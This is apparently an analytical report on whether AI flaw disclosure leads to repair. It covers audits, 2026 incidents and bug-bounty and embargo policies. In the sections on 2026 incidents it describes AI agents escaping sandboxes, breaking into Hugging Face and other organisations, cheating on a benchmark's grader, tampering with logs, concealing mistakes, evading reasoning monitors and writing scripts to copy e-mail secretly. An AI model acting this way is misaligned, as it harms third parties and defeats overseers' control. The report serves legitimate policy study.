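Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's Gender Shades audit tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The software was wrong for about 1% of white men but up to 35% of darker-skinned women. The researchers published the results and named the companies.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested the software again on the same benchmark in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates by 5.72 to 8.3 points. The paper also tested software from two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's was wrong for 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's for 22.50%. Their overall error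 rates were only 8.66% and 6.60%, which shows that a low average can hide a high error rate in one group.

This comparison measures repair, because outsiders ran the same test before and after the companies changed their products, but it is weaker evidence that publicity caused the repair. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in the first round, so their software might have been improving too, from a worse start. The named companies might already have been working on new versions, or might have tuned them to a benchmark they now knew about. Still, Microsoft publicly explained how it had changed its training data and testing to make the software work equally well across skin tones and genders. The simplest explanation is that being named at least sped up the companies' repairs.

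Allmendinger and colleagues cite a second case, from outside AI. Hans Christensen and colleagues found that American mines had fewer injuries once the law made their operators include safety records in their financial reports. As with the facial-analysis audit, the outcome was a practical improvement rather than a change in wording. Mine operators also had to report what had happened at their own mines, whereas most AI warnings in filings describe what might happen at any company.

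Individual AI companies have also changed or withdrawn products after an incident. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Meta shut down Facebook's face-recognition system in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Snap added safeguards to its chatbot My AI. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute these changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press, not to the companies' own disclosures. Richards and colleagues describe a similar case in Detroit, where the police announced new safeguards on their use of facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

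This evidence gives little direct support for voluntary reporting, because outside researchers published the facial-analysis results and the law required the mine operators to disclose. Laseter could reply that voluntary reports help other companies avoid the same mistake, a benefit that none of these studies tried to measure. But there is little evidence so far that a company will repair a flaw because it announced the flaw itself.

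### What the successful cases had in common

The facial-analysis audit and the mine-safety rule share four features: somebody could measure the defect, the public knew which firm was responsible, the measurement was repeated, and the audience could penalize the firm for a poor result. Few AI incidents have all four, which suggests why publicity about an incident might not lead to repair, though two cases can't establish that all four are necessary.

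The facial-analysis audit measured error rates on a fixed set of photographs, which gave companies a number they could try to lower. Many AI incidents, by contrast, are single events. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and nobody can tell from one conversation how likely it was to do so again. A tester would need to run many similar conversations and count the bad answers. The same method works for jailbreaks, but the tester needs fresh variants each time, because a developer can block the published wording while close variants still get through. This was less of a concern for the facial-analysis audit.

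**A named firm.** Most incidents meet this condition, since Richards and colleagues could identify both the developer and the deployer in 71.5% of cases. Incidents of deliberate misuse meet it much less often. Of the 3,828 such incidents in the data Allmendinger and colleagues collected, 1,706 have no company listed as the system's provider or deployer. Naming a firm is also not sufficient, given how few responses the best-known companies made. Responsibility is less clear when one company's chatbot runs on another company's model.

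Most AI incidents lack a repeat measurement. An incident database records that something went wrong, and its editors may add later news, but nobody routinely retests the system. Retesting a hosted model would often be cheap, because a tester needs only ordinary access to the product. The main obstacle may be the developer's terms of use. For an open-weight model, a tester can check whether a corrected version works but not how many people are still running the old one.

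**Companies may disclose more when the people harmed can penalize them.** Someone whose privacy a company has violated can complain, sue or take their business elsewhere. When a search engine's changes deprive independent news outlets of readers, the public is harmed but hardly anyone has grounds to sue. Allmendinger and colleagues think this is why companies cover nearly half of privacy and discrimination incidents in their filings and almost none of the harms to society. They didn't observe these penalties, so they can't confirm the explanation, but two other patterns fit it. Companies never mentioned the relevant type of risk for 42% of fraud incidents. In these cases, scam victims bear the loss, and the law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post. Amazon had warned of the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, perhaps because a single failure is too small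 to matter to investors in a company that size.

When a researcher reports a jailbreak under a permanent non-disclosure agreement, publicity may have no way to contribute to a fix. The researcher can measure how often the jailbreak works, but the public doesn't learn which company's model is affected, no outsider is asked to test the model again, and no customer or regulator gets the chance to object. The developer may still fix the jailbreak out of conscience or self-interest.

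### The study that would settle the matter

Existing studies can't show whether publicly known flaws get a verified fix sooner than similar undisclosed flaws. They start from incidents that journalists had already reported, so they have no undisclosed group for comparison.

An independent coordinator that receives flaw reports could run the comparison. It would measure the time to repair from the day the developer learned of each flaw. Under coordinated disclosure, companies often publish only once they have a fix, so measuring from publication would make disclosed flaws seem to get repaired almost instantly.

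The published and unpublished flaws also need to be similar. If developers choose what to publish, they may well choose the flaws that were easy to fix. Matching flaws by type, severity and kind of model would help, but random assignment would work better. The coordinator could randomly give half of the reports a 30-day embargo and the other half a 180-day embargo, then compare repairs during the five months when only the first half are public. Because publishing a working method for getting weapons instructions from a model would be too dangerous, the coordinator could restrict the trial to less dangerous flaws, such as biased answers, or publish only the developer's name and a general description of each flaw.

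Testers who did not know which flaws were public would then check each one every week or two, using new variants. They might count a flaw as fixed once the harmful behaviour appeared in fewer than 5% of trials and remained below that rate in the next version of the model. The calculation has to include flaws that are never fixed. Suppose a developer fixes five flaws in a week and never fixes another five. If the analyst counts only the repaired flaws, the average time to a fix is one week, and the developer looks excellent despite having ignored half of its reports. A better analysis would track the share of flaws still open after each week and compare the rates at which public and non-public flaws are fixed.

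Such a trial would not have to be enormous. Let h be the repair rate for public flaws divided by the rate for private ones. By a standard formula for two equal groups, the trial would need about 31.4 / (ln h)² verified fixes to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would need about 66 fixes if publicity doubles the repair rate, and about 191 if publicity raises it by half. The actual number would be somewhat higher, because a developer that repairs a public jailbreak may also close a private one that works in a similar way, which would make publicity look less effective than it is.

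Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would publish how long each developer took to respond. Those figures would be evidence of whether disclosure leads to repair only if the clearinghouse also retested the fixes and varied the embargoes.

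## What followed the disclosures of 2026

Incident counts rarely show the order in which a company found a flaw, acted on it and told somebody. Records of a few incidents from 2026 show at least part of that order. The best is OpenAI's timeline of the Hugging Face break-in, which times many events to the minute. The sample is small, and all of it comes from two companies.

| Incident | Happened | Developer found out | Affected party heard | Public heard, and from whom | Main measures | Outside check | Similar event later |
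| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI model posts private test results on GitHub | By early May | Unclear | No outside victim known | 20 July, from OpenAI | Withdrawal, new safeguards, return to internal use | None known | Yes, in July |
| OpenAI agent reads non-public Australian Medicare data | 18 June | Unclear | 10 September | Unclear | Australian forensic inquiry | The same inquiry | Yes, in July |
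| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July, though it had already found the intrusion | 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI's part on 21 July | New test environment, wider monitoring, training pauses | METR and Redwood Research, on the agents' conduct | Yes, on 20 September |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July, from Anthropic | Halt to external cyber tests, pause in riskier training | None known | Fourth case disclosed by September, possibly older |
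| Six cases of misbehaviour at OpenAI | From October 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | 16 September, from OpenAI | New disclosure procedure | None known | Yes, on 20 September |
| OpenAI agent leaves its sandbox during training | 20 September | Within minutes | Unclear | By 25 September, from OpenAI | Broader pause in training and testing | None known | Unclear |
| OpenAI agent writes scripts to copy e-mail secretly | Some weeks before 18 November | Unclear | Scripts never ran | 18 November, from OpenAI | Unclear | None known | Too soon to tell |

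The discovery date is unclear for five of the seven entries, so nobody can work out from them how long a typical repair took.

### A repair that lasted two days

In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI traces the agents' behaviour to the spring. Agents that could not finish their training tasks began leaving notes for one another on an internal service that supplied software packages. By 26 May some had used that service to gain internet access they were not supposed to have. An internal team noticed at about that time, but the leaders who later handled the problem did not learn how significant the team's observations were. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

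The agents' traffic brought the package service down on 4 July. Staff investigating the outage found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. Over the next two days, staff took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service without the weakness they had found, and privately told its maker, JFrog. This was ordinary coordinated disclosure of a defect that could be located and patched. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents still working on the same tasks reached the internet again through a different vulnerability.

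Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, partly through flaws in Hugging Face's software. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the company's investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions and found that the agents had accessed no customer content except five datasets apparently linked to cybersecurity tests. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alarm flagged suspicious activity inside OpenAI's network. The following day OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, asked Hugging Face about them, and learned that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

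OpenAI and California's attorney general give different accounts of how the company discovered the incident. In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Rob Bonta, the attorney general, sued the company in November. He writes in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that, by OpenAI's own account, it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI's timeline doesn't quite match either version. Its own alarm did go off, but for activity on its internal network, and the activity was connected to the break-in only through an exchange between the companies.

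OpenAI took longer to contain the models than to announce the incident. It began stopping the tests by 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family. These were unreleased models on the company's own servers, which should be about the easiest kind to withdraw.

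### The slower disclosures

OpenAI told the public about its part in the break-in within two days of the alarm. Its other disclosures were mostly slower. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes one that took at least ten weeks. An unreleased model had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, got onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI withdrew the model and later returned it to internal use with better safeguards. Before disclosing the incident, OpenAI publicised the model's success in mathematics without mentioning the problem.

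In Australia, an affected party went uninformed for about as long. On 18 June an OpenAI agent allegedly accessed non-public data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and the government reportedly heard of it 12 weeks later, on 10 September, according to Denar.mk's *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор*, a Macedonian retelling of a magazine article. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a forensic investigation into whether the agent had reached other government systems. This case is much less well documented than the Hugging Face incident, and it's unclear when OpenAI found out. The company may have been slow to detect the access, or it may have known in June and withheld a warning.

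Anthropic disclosed its first cases on 30 July. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that three models had breached real organisations during wrongly configured tests going back to April. A fourth case followed by September. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* summarises all four:

- Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.
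- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, which real systems installed. (Anadolu put the number of systems at 15.)
- An internal research model compromised unrelated accounts before backing off.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 accessed a third party's system and read a user's personal information after failing in its attempts to abort.

Anthropic appears to have added the Opus 4.6 case last. Because that model is older than Opus 4.7, the case may be an old incident discovered late rather than a sign that the earlier repairs had failed.

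After newspapers reported further misbehaviour by its agents, OpenAI responded on X that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. On 16 September it released a procedure for routine disclosure, along with six cases. As Fried and Sabin describe it, any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment staff assign it to one of three tracks. Cases that are ready for disclosure should become public within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, mostly those involving third parties, go on a slower track. OpenAI may publish an early notice, but it may have to hold back the details because of legal or security obligations.

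These targets can shorten only the delay after somebody flags a case. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes its six cases as behaviour the company observed in the previous six months, but in one of them, models had uploaded files to public hosting sites in October 2025 and January 2026. OpenAI presumably noticed those uploads months after they happened, so a six-day target would have made little difference. The slower track also covers many of the cases that matter most to outsiders, because those involve a third party who may have been harmed.

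By mid-November OpenAI had made 27 loss-of-control incidents public but had told state investigators of more than 80, according to California's complaint. If so, the public had heard of about a third at most. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the larger figure comes from OpenAI's own reports to the state and doesn't mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some of the unpublished cases may be trivial, and others may still be on the slower track. No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified.

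### What the companies changed

The most concrete measures were repairs to the test environment. OpenAI removed the package service from the environment where the agents had been working, and now requires high-risk code to run in isolated virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, in case one fails. This is a better response than the patch of early July, which could work only if OpenAI had found the hole that mattered. Even so, on 20 September, after the hardening, an agent in a training run allegedly left its sandbox and used an outside chatbot.

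Monitoring seems to have improved more. OpenAI now requires automated monitors to read the written reasoning of models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or in tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But staff had improved those monitors by studying that incident, so the September escape was a fairer test. OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes in September, whereas it had taken nearly eight weeks to understand what was happening after a team first saw agents on the internet in late May.

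California alleges that nothing stopped the run automatically after the escape was detected, and that it continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If the September alert counted as severe, staff missed that limit by an hour and a half. OpenAI had said in August that it was still building the tools to shut down tests when nobody responds.

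Monitoring also depends on models continuing to write down what they are about to do. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. In *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI warns customers who build on its models that the monitor can stop a conversation but can also miss problems, so they should still have a person approve consequential actions.

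Changes to the models themselves are the hardest to assess. OpenAI is adding training that rewards a model for recognising an impossible task and stopping, and for distrusting unauthorised instructions from other agents. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. Similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, according to thezvi, who expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve. That is his judgement, not a measurement, but the scores don't show a large improvement between the two models.

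Training against one flaw may have produced another. In the case OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing e-mail to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist prompt injection.

The companies also paused training. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) later reported that the company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Anthropic had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After the September escape, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever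 they had access to tools. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) links that pause to the escape, while the Associated Press links it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

A pause prevents new incidents while it lasts and gives engineers time, but it repairs nothing by itself. OpenAI says it used the August pause to harden its research systems and move staff to safety work. The escape came about three weeks after the largest run restarted, which is evidence that OpenAI's earlier repairs did not cover everything. It involved an unidentified research model, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI restarted the largest run too early.

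In late September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. This is probably the clearest case in 2026 of a developer acting on a flaw before customers had the model. Cancelling a release would not have protected Hugging Face, however, because the model that did most of the damage in July was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A developer that keeps using a cancelled model internally still has to contain it. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, and its similar scores make it hard to tell whether the company removed the flaw or found safeguards it considered adequate.

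### What the outside reviewers could check

Two evaluation groups, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the Hugging Face incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at OpenAI's premises. They say OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board. Within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to get the test's scoring program to accept the cheating, and also tried to tamper with logs.

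This supports OpenAI's account of how the agents behaved, but the investigators were studying that behaviour, not testing whether the new network would be secure. OpenAI also asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), though the web version by Wijk and colleagues gives the start as 26 June. Both periods leave out late May, when one of OpenAI's own teams first saw agents on the internet and the company missed its best chance to prevent the break-in.

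METR has since described what a fuller investigation would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists several steps, including running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, investigators would also retrain models without parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. Retraining would come closest to showing the cause, but it would be expensive. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* at the forum LessWrong wanted investigators to have the access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash, by law if necessary.

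Some of this access may be coming. In November OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings. The evaluators had not yet issued their reports when OpenAI announced the agreements.

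### Faulty test environments or faulty models

Thallam blames the failures on badly built test environments, and the Anthropic cases support his argument best. Those tests were connected to the internet by mistake. Opus 4.7 was assigned to attack a fictional company and attacked a real one with a similar name. Without the connection, the same behaviour would have harmed nobody. The Hugging Face record also supports his argument. OpenAI had agents sharing credentials on a service that could reach the internet, left its customer safeguards off to measure the models' full capabilities, and let the tests continue after an alarm. Bonta likewise calls the attack foreseeable and the test environment flawed, but adds that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively.

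Poor test design also contributed. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those may be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing the impossible tasks, or giving agents an accepted way to report them, would be an easy fix.

The strongest evidence against Thallam comes from agents that had the same access and behaved differently. Some read about the attack on the message board and declined to take part. One called it "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Another noted in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure and paused, but carried on after a different agent posted "GO". Since the network was the same, it can't explain why one agent stopped and another continued. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its models'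 tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. These are the company's own results, but they suggest that the models' conduct can change a great deal without any change to the network.

Training seems to have made that conduct more likely. OpenAI found that agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more often as one of the training runs behind the main July model progressed, and that some had earned rewards for doing so. Several of the six September cases had little to do with containment. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data during training. In 27 instances, an unreleased Astra-family model wrote instructions to ignore developer messages into its own summaries of earlier work.

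This explanation suits OpenAI somewhat, since a surprising model is less embarrassing than a badly run test. But the company admitted to both, and outsiders who read the agents' messages also found deliberate cheating. Researchers warn in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

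An on-call team that stopped the test in June would probably have spared Hugging Face, but containment has to work even against agents that keep looking for a way out. Developers can repair and test containment within weeks, so it makes sense for them to start there. They still need to improve the models' conduct, because customers will give the same kinds of model access to e-mail, files and payments, where there may be no sandbox.

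### What the order of events can prove

Some repairs came before the public was told, so disclosure clearly did not cause them. OpenAI rebuilt its package service two weeks before it announced anything and began stopping the ExploitGym tests the day before its announcement. It had also withdrawn the model that posted on GitHub by the time the public heard of the case. A company can evidently act on a flaw without publicity, at least when the flaw disrupts its own work.

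The broader measures, including required monitoring and the training pauses, came after 21 July. OpenAI's private repair in early July was narrow and its public response was sweeping, but it had learned only on 20 July, the day before the announcement, that its agents had broken into another firm. The timing therefore doesn't show how much of the response was due to publicity and how much to learning how serious the incident was. OpenAI also cites the capabilities of its coming Astra model as a reason for the new safeguards, and thezvi likewise attributes the forcefulness of the response to those capabilities.

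OpenAI's actions have at least a stated link to outside pressure. The company promised a disclosure procedure in response to press reports, and said its agreements with the four evaluators support its commitments under the White House accord. It announced those agreements in the same week as California's lawsuit, but it had signed the accord in September, so the lawsuit is unlikely to be the main cause. If publicity worked here, much of it came from people OpenAI did not control, so these cases are weak evidence of what voluntary disclosure achieves when nobody else is about to publish.

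More disclosures don't necessarily mean more incidents. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that tracks reported incidents, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. Agents may be misbehaving more, but people have also been looking harder for incidents. After July, OpenAI searched the records of millions of past training and test runs for similar behaviour, and a search that large will turn up old incidents whether or not new ones are becoming more common.

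The effect of telling an affected party is much easier to trace. Once OpenAI asked Hugging Face about the credentials it had found, the two companies could connect their investigations within a day. JFrog could fix its software for other customers only after it learned of the vulnerabilities, and OpenAI says it worked with JFrog to check the patches. Australia could not look for further intrusions by an agent it did not know about. In each case, the affected party could do something OpenAI could not do for it. If the reported dates are right, Australia's investigators started 12 weeks later than they might have, and later repairs to OpenAI's models could not make up for the delay.

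## Whether reporting rules bring flaws out or hide them

AI developers now invite private reports of flaws in their products, like the one OpenAI sent JFrog in July. But many developers exclude jailbreaks, or accept reports of them only from people who agree to confidentiality. Their reporting channels work best for flaws that resemble ordinary software defects.

### How coordinated disclosure works

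Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets exact deadlines, so its steps are the easiest to follow. It covers flaws that the company's model Claude finds in other people's software, not flaws in Claude. The new deadlines apply to reports from 1 January 2027 onward.

1. Report: a human researcher confirms what Claude found and sends it privately to the people who maintain the software, with a suggested patch if there is one.
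2. Triage: the maintainer checks the flaw and judges how serious it is. Anthropic generally accepts that judgement unless it has credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw. If nobody answers within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.
3. Notice to every affected vendor: if many projects share the flaw, Anthropic aims to tell all of them before the public hears.
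4. Embargo: Anthropic keeps the flaw private for 30 days if it is critical or high in severity and for 45 days otherwise. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is 7 days.
5. Fix: the maintainer releases a patch, which ends the embargo early.
6. Publication: Anthropic generally waits 30 days after the patch before it publishes full technical details, so that users have time to install it.

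The end date stops a maintainer from keeping a flaw secret by doing nothing. Anthropic's previous deadline was 90 days. OpenAI has its own five-stage plan for flaws that AI finds, in which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*).

The same routine works for AI companies when the defect is ordinary. Researchers at the start-up Hacktron AI used a vulnerability in OpenAI's forum software to get into an employee's ChatGPT account and the company's private code. They were taking part in OpenAI's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities, according to Rai in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*.

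### What an embargo is for when no complete fix will come

An embargo on an ordinary flaw ends with a patch that users can install. When a jailbreak has no complete fix, an embargo can still give the developer time to train a filter on the reported examples, and give other developers time to test their own models. But when the embargo ends, users have nothing to install and anyone can copy the published prompt. With prompt injection, though, an early warning helps the owner of an agent even if the developer has no fix, because the owner can cut off the agent's access to e-mail.

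Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has tried to separate flaws that need an embargo from flaws that don't. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* defines a security vulnerability as a reproducible flaw that people widely agree is undesirable, that attackers could soon use to do concrete harm, and that has a specific and feasible technical fix. Transluce tells the developer about these flaws before the public. It classes most other problems with a model's conduct as behavioural flaws. It counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, although they fit the definition slightly awkwardly because a developer can often block the reported version but not every variant.

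For a flaw of that kind, there are three main alternatives to publishing everything on a fixed date.

One option is to publish that the flaw exists but not how to use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose roughly this. They would let secrecy agreements cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable waiting period. Customers would learn that a safeguard had failed, but they would have to take the researcher's word for it, and the news might prompt others to look for the method.

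Another option is to wait for a mitigation and then publish the method. This makes sense if the mitigation also stops close variants, but somebody has to decide when it is good enough. If the developer decides, the embargo may never end. In its main bug bounty, which covers ordinary security flaws, Anthropic asks researchers to disclose nothing until they have its written confirmation, and the policy itself sets no deadline for it.

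The most restrictive choice is to tell only governments. This suits a jailbreak that yields weapons instructions, but it can prevent outside experts from checking a report before a government acts on it. The June order against Claude Fable 5 followed a jailbreak report that outsiders could not read. Anthropic showed the White House's copy to Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and who said Anthropic was not paying her. She told The Atlantic (quoted in Willison, 2026) that Fable had refused to review some insecure code for security problems but had complied when asked to fix it. She called this "the model working as intended". She may be wrong, but few other experts could have challenged her assessment before customers lost the model.

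For a jailbreak that can't be fully fixed, the best policy seems to be a fixed date for announcing that it exists and no fixed date for publishing the method. This keeps the developer under deadline pressure without releasing the prompt.

### Which flaws vendors agree to hear about

Piao, Li and Woods collected the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors for *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (USENIX Security 2026). They found no reporting channel at 96 vendors (36%), not even an e-mail address for security reports. Another 40% ran a bug bounty. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws. The table shows how often policies accepted or excluded some of the flaws they named.

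| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 |

Only 3 of the 264 vendors, or about 1%, explicitly accepted jailbreak reports. Vendors were much more willing to receive reports of flaws that expose customers' data or their own trade secrets. Google accepts reports of model extraction partly because a model's weights are valuable intellectual property.

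Vendors gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight said that the flaws had no demonstrable impact, seven that the behaviour was expected, five that nobody could reproduce it reliably, and four that the risk was low. Only two said that a patch was impossible, though one of them was OpenAI. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and full mitigation may be infeasible. Its first reason holds when someone tricks a chatbot into swearing, but not when a chatbot helps someone build a weapon, because the victims are outside the session.

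These figures probably understate how many vendors would act on a report of an AI flaw. The largest group, 115 vendors, had reporting channels but said nothing specific about AI, and some of them fix AI flaws anyway. The maker of the coding tool Cursor, for example, has patched a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code. Piao, Li and Woods also could not examine private programmes, and their data ends in August 2025, before several of the newer channels opened. But having a channel doesn't guarantee a response. Piao, Li and Woods recount that Boucher and colleagues told several companies that hidden characters could disrupt their language software, and most of the model providers made no fix at the time.

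Someone who finds a flaw also needs to know that reporting it is safe. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% had a safe-harbour clause, compared with 18% of the others. But the clause may not protect someone who reports a jailbreak. In its main bounty policy, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its rules, and Anthropic alone decides what counts as good faith. The policy excludes jailbreaks from its scope but gives an e-mail address for reporting them, so the person reporting one can't tell whether the promise applies.

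### Sending one report to everyone affected

Longpre and Appel (2025) wrote in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers don't report flaws, or tell only one developer when several have the same problem. They called for a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass reports on. The FLARE-AI form is a first piece of this.

Longpre and colleagues designed it after comparing 12 existing reporting systems and consulting 49 experts. The information these systems collected varied widely. OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd had 7 fields, while the form from MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI, had 53. Most forms identified the model only by name, although developers said they also needed the version, the user's location, and whether the person had reached the model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Only two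 forms included a question about whether the finder had already gone public, which recipients consider critical for deciding which reports to handle first.

The new form has up to 30 questions, six of them required. The software turns the answers into a report in a standard format that other programs can read, then suggests recipients. If the finder names a model, the list includes that model's developer, along with relevant coordinators and incident databases. The software sends the report to each recipient the finder chooses. By default it stores nothing, so a finder can also download the report and send it privately. The form does not process reports that involve child sexual abuse material, because merely possessing the evidence can be a crime, and instead directs those finders to the proper authorities.

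The tool came out in July 2026, and it is unclear how much people have used it since. Longpre and colleagues describe only trials of early prototypes, in which security researchers filed reports on real flaws they had found earlier. The designers fixed the confusing terms and missing answer options that the trials revealed. The trials did not test whether developers act faster on such reports, which Longpre and colleagues leave to future research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, and reports can feed into CERT/CC's coordination process. But as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, the project depends on developers choosing to engage.

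### Secrecy agreements and who grades the report

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaints about secrecy are easy to check, because the developers publish their terms. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays participants up to $35,000 for each universal jailbreak that exposes detailed biological dangers. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they may not discuss any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", without Anthropic's consent. In July OpenAI (2026) made its biological bounty permanent, kept it private and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The agreement for an earlier round covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026).

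Some of this secrecy has an obvious purpose. Anthropic gives participants a set of dangerous biology questions that should not be posted online. Variants of a fixed jailbreak may also still work on the same model or a competitor's. That risk is a good reason to keep the prompts secret for a long time, but a weak reason to hide that a safeguard failed and how long the repair took. Anthropic gives most software maintainers 30 or 45 days before it publicly discloses flaws in their software.

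Secrecy requirements also keep some people from reporting flaws to developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that many people who find jailbreaks publish them on X instead, and a Hacker News commenter with relevant interests said that signing a secrecy agreement was "a lot to ask". Nobody seems to have counted how many reports developers lose this way.

Even well-connected testers have little say in what happens to a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that when FAR.AI reports a flaw, companies listen but dispute how severe it is, set their own timetable for updating safeguards and do not promise to act. One company may show little interest in a finding that another puts in its top category.

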